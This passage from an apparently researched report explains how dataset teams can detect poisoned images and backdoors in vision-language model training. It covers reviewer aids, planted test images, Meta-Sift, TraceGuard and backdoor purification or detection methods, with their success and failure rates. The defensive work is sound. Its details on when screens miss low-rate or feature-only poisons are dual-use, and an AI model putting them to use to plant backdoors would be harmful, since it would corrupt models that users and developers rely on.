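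Men, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons*, tested three ways to make small differences between pictures easier to see:

- **Amplification** doubles the difference between each pixel and the same pixel in the original. If an alteration raised a red value from 135 to 141, the viewer sees 147.
- **Zoom** shows part of the picture at twice its normal size.
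- **Flicker** switches rapidly between the picture and its original, so that any difference appears to flash.

Participants compared two distorted copies with the original and chose the closer one or, in the flicker version, the one that flickered more. From more than 1.7 million answers, the researchers concluded that these aids generally helped people distinguish small differences in quality. *Fine-grained subjective visual quality assessment for high-fidelity compressed images* (2024) describes a proposed JPEG test method that also uses doubled differences and flicker.

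The experiment by Men and colleagues covered seven kinds of distortion, including blur, noise and compression, but no poisoned images. Participants also knew the pictures were distorted, whereas a dataset reviewer has to decide whether anything is wrong.

Amplification and flicker need the original image, and a team that has the original can use software to find the changes. So these aids are more useful for showing a reviewer what changed in an image that software has flagged. Zoom doesn't need the original, but it hides the rest of the image, where the alteration may be.

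Software can also raise the contrast of a single image by exaggerating how much each pixel differs from its surroundings. This might make faint grain visible in a clear sky, but it would also exaggerate natural texture and compression marks, so reviewers might flag many more unaltered images. The technique could plausibly help reviewers, but no one appears to have published a test of it on poisoned images.

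The case for showing reviewers the original files at full resolution is simpler, because compressed review copies can hide alterations and fixing this may only require changing settings. No experiment has measured how many more altered images reviewers would catch with the original files.

Adding a "looks altered" answer to ordinary labelling tasks would also take little effort, but it is untested. It would let annotators report a strange texture without voting against the label.

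Someone would then have to follow up the reports. If annotators used the new answer for only 1 per cent of the 665,000 samples in LLaVA-1.5's mixture, they would produce 6,650 reports, which would take about 111 hours to follow up at a minute each. A bonus for each report might make annotators more willing to take the extra time, but it would also encourage false alarms.

### Planting known altered images

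Many airports test their baggage screeners during normal work with a system called threat image projection. Now and then, the X-ray machine inserts a stored picture of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real bag. After the screener decides, a message reveals that the threat was artificial. Supervisors can then calculate what share of the planted threats each screener catches. Security agencies generally keep these rates confidential, so there is more public evidence that planting threats is practical than that it makes screeners better.

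Evans and colleagues similarly slipped old mammograms into radiologists' normal work. The radiologists missed far more cancers there than in the laboratory, which suggests that dataset teams should also measure how much reviewers miss during normal work.

To do this, a team could take photographs it trusts, make small random changes to some of them and mix them all into the review. The altered photographs would serve as gold items for tampering, and the team could measure the false-alarm rate on the unaltered ones. The changes don't have to work as poisons, so the team never needs to make a harmful image.

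If the team plants 100 altered images among 10,000 others and reviewers flag 14, the estimated hit rate is 14 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 9 to 22 per cent. At 3.3 seconds per image, reviewers would see a planted image about every five and a half minutes. Making altered images less rare might also help reviewers stay attentive.

Knowing the hit rate also helps the team interpret a review that finds nothing. Suppose reviewers look at 30,000 randomly chosen pictures, and follow-up shows that none of the pictures they flagged was altered. If their hit rate is 49.4 per cent, the team can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one picture in 4,900 is altered. If it is 14 per cent, the limit is about one in 1,400.

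These limits apply only to alterations about as visible as the planted ones. Hit rates in the student experiment varied widely with the type of change, so an average could be misleading. The team should plant several types and report a rate for each. It also needs a list of the planted images so it can remove them all before training.

### How Meta-Sift finds clean images

Because neither people nor older software could reliably choose the clean reference images that some defences need, Zeng and colleagues developed a program called Meta-Sift. It relies on the idea that a model trained on clean images will predict poisoned ones badly. Trying every way of dividing a dataset would take far too long, so Meta-Sift uses a shortcut:

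1. It trains an image classifier on the whole dataset for one pass.
2. In a second pass, it gives each image a weight between 0 and 1, which controls how much the classifier learns from that image.
3. After each batch, it adjusts the weighting to reduce the influence of images that the classifier predicts badly.
4. It repeats the process several times from different random starting points, which produces several classifiers.
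5. It randomly crops, rotates, flips and blurs the images, has each classifier score a different version, and averages the scores. It keeps the highest-scoring images in each category.

The researchers used Meta-Sift and five older methods to choose 1,000 images from poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. The table gives the share of clean images among the 100 that each method chose from the category under attack. The last column covers all 12 attacks in the comparison.

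| How the software chooses images | Wrong labels only | Feature-only poison A | Feature-only poison B | Label and image changed | Attacks on which it did worse than random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 83.3% | 90% | 90% | 66.7% | |
| Closeness to the category's average picture | 92% | 90% | 90% | 63% | 2 of 12 |
| Closeness to a typical picture reconstructed from a model | 93.3% | 0% | 72.7% | 62% | 7 of 12 |
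| Absence of unusual features inside a model | 82.7% | 94% | 87% | 76% | 3 of 12 |
| How slowly a model learns the image | 69% | 82% | 92.4% | 67% | 6 of 12 |
| Influence of the image on the model's own error | 72% | 88.3% | 91.7% | 70.3% | 7 of 12 |
| Meta-Sift | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 of 12 |

Meta-Sift also selected no poisoned images in tests on three ten-category samples of ImageNet. Its selections worked well as reference sets. One poison detector caught 88.54 per cent of poisoned images when it used Meta-Sift's selection as its reference, compared with 89.27 per cent when it used a set known to be clean and 44.88 per cent when it used a randomly chosen set.

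Meta-Sift can reliably pick out only about 5 per cent of a dataset as clean, which is too little to train a good model. It also needs images sorted into categories, so it would have to be adapted for captions and conversations. In the main tests, at least a tenth of the targeted category was poisoned, a far higher share than one image in 10,000.

Meta-Sift could help reviewers by supplying clean examples for comparison. Such examples reduced false alarms in the student experiment. Meta-Sift doesn't produce a list of suspicious images for reviewers to check.

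### Screening image-text collections

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) screens collections of images and text for patterns that might teach a model a false association. It uses a pretrained model to find examples with similar images or similar texts, then checks, for instance, whether the same phrase appears with very different images, or whether an image's text differs from the texts of similar images. It ranks all the examples by several such signs and removes a group that ranks high on more than one.

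In tests across 19 attack settings, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4 per cent of poisoned examples and 5.4 per cent of clean ones. A filter that uses a vision-language model to check whether the text fits the picture removed 46.9 per cent of the poisoned examples and 23.0 per cent of the clean ones. Some of the attacks used plausible image-text pairs, which such a filter is likely to keep.

TraceGuard's average is high, but it failed in some tests. It removed 91.33 per cent of the poisoned examples in one attack, yet the attack still succeeded about as often as before. Li and colleagues tested another attack at four poisoning rates below 5 per cent of the collection, and TraceGuard missed the poisons at all four. It also removed 5 to 10 per cent of the examples from poison-free collections with a single source, and 20 per cent from a poison-free collection with mixed sources.

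Screens can fail on other kinds of training data. *DPOison-VL* (2026) tested three filters on poisoned preference data, which teaches a model which of two answers to prefer, and the best filter did about as well as random selection.

### When a flagged image looks normal

Suppose LLaVA-1.5's mixture contained 100 altered images and TraceGuard performed at its average rates, which is optimistic because it has trouble with low poisoning rates. TraceGuard would remove 98 altered images and about 35,900 clean ones. One person could look at all of these in about 33 hours, for roughly $300 at $9 an hour.

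If the team restored every image that looked normal to the reviewer, about 50 of the 98 altered images would return to the training set at the students' hit rate for noise-like changes. At the experts' rate for feature-only poisons, 84 would return.

That an image looks normal is a poor reason to overrule the software that flagged it. Reviewers can contribute more by finding out why the software flagged a group of images. A repeated phrase may come from a shop's standard product description, or a cluster may consist of placeholders for missing pictures. Reviewers can also check whether the images share a website or contributor. If the explanation is harmless, the team can restore the whole group.

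Reviewers can also notice when the software is removing too much of one subject, language or source. Li and colleagues warn that uneven removal could change the makeup of the remaining data, and that a flag doesn't prove a contributor meant harm. If a flagged group has no clear explanation, the team can often leave it out, since LLaVA-1.5 did almost as well with half of its training data.

### Checking or cleaning the trained model

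A team can also look for the effects of poisoning in the finished model. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to remove a backdoor without finding the images that caused it. Fine-tuning adapts an already trained model to a task by changing its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. One can think of these changes as movement in many directions at once. The researchers found that backdoors depend on a few directions that normal fine-tuning hardly uses.

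OrthoPurify briefly fine-tunes the original model on 64 clean samples to learn the normal directions. It then removes any main direction in the suspect model that differs from these by more than 50 degrees. In the main tests, which covered two models, two tasks and six attacks, the attacks worked on 82 to 100 per cent of inputs containing the attacker's pattern before cleaning and on none afterwards. Performance on clean inputs mostly held up, although one question-answering score fell from 70.18 to 61.39.

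OrthoPurify needs the model's weights from before fine-tuning and treats them as clean, so it can't remove a backdoor that was already there. In the main tests, Yang and colleagues used poisoned examples with changed answers, so those results don't show how well the method would work against feature-only poisons.

In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) look for poisoning by comparing a fine-tuned language model's output with that of the original model. Their program first picks the three tasks, out of 141, on which the two models' word predictions differ most. It then collects both models' responses on these tasks and reports poisoning if a word or phrase appears in at least 60 per cent of the fine-tuned model's responses and in none of the original's.

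The method correctly identified the poisoned task for 56 of 108 poisoned models, including 45 of the 53 on which the attack worked well. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. But Sun and colleagues tested only text models, and their method depends on having the poisoned task on its list. When they removed that task, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean.

Neither method identifies the altered images, so a team that cleans its model but keeps the same data may have the same problem when it retrains.

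### Which remedies to put first

No study has compared all these changes on the same collection, so the ranking below is a judgement based on cost and the available evidence. The best order for a team depends on its resources.

| Remedy | Small team with an instruction-tuning corpus | Maintainer of a web-scale corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Originals and hashes | 1 | 1 |
| Automatic screening | 2 | 2 |
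| Checking or cleaning the trained model | 3 | 5 |
| Review with planted images | 4 | 3 |
| Better viewing and a "looks altered" answer | 5 | 4 |

A small team can start by downloading well-known image collections from their original publishers and checking its own copies against them. It can then screen the whole corpus. Li and colleagues measured the main processing steps on collections of up to about 600,000 examples, close to the size of LLaVA-1.5's mixture. OrthoPurify is also a realistic option, because the team will usually have the weights of the model it started from and can put together 64 trusted samples. A full human review is feasible too, and the team can plant images to measure how much it misses. Better viewing conditions come last because they have the least evidence, but the team can still change the display settings on the first day.

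For a web-scale maintainer, recording hashes at the first download is urgent, because nobody can recreate that record once the pictures have changed. Screening is harder to rely on, since LAION-5B is nearly 10,000 times as large as the largest collection in the TraceGuard timing tests. If the software flagged 5.4 per cent of LAION-5B, people would have about 316 million images to check, costing roughly $2.6 million in wages. Reviewers would have to check samples of the flagged groups, with planted images to measure what they miss. Model checks come last because the maintainer may not train a model, and a model trained from scratch on the corpus has no earlier clean version for comparison.
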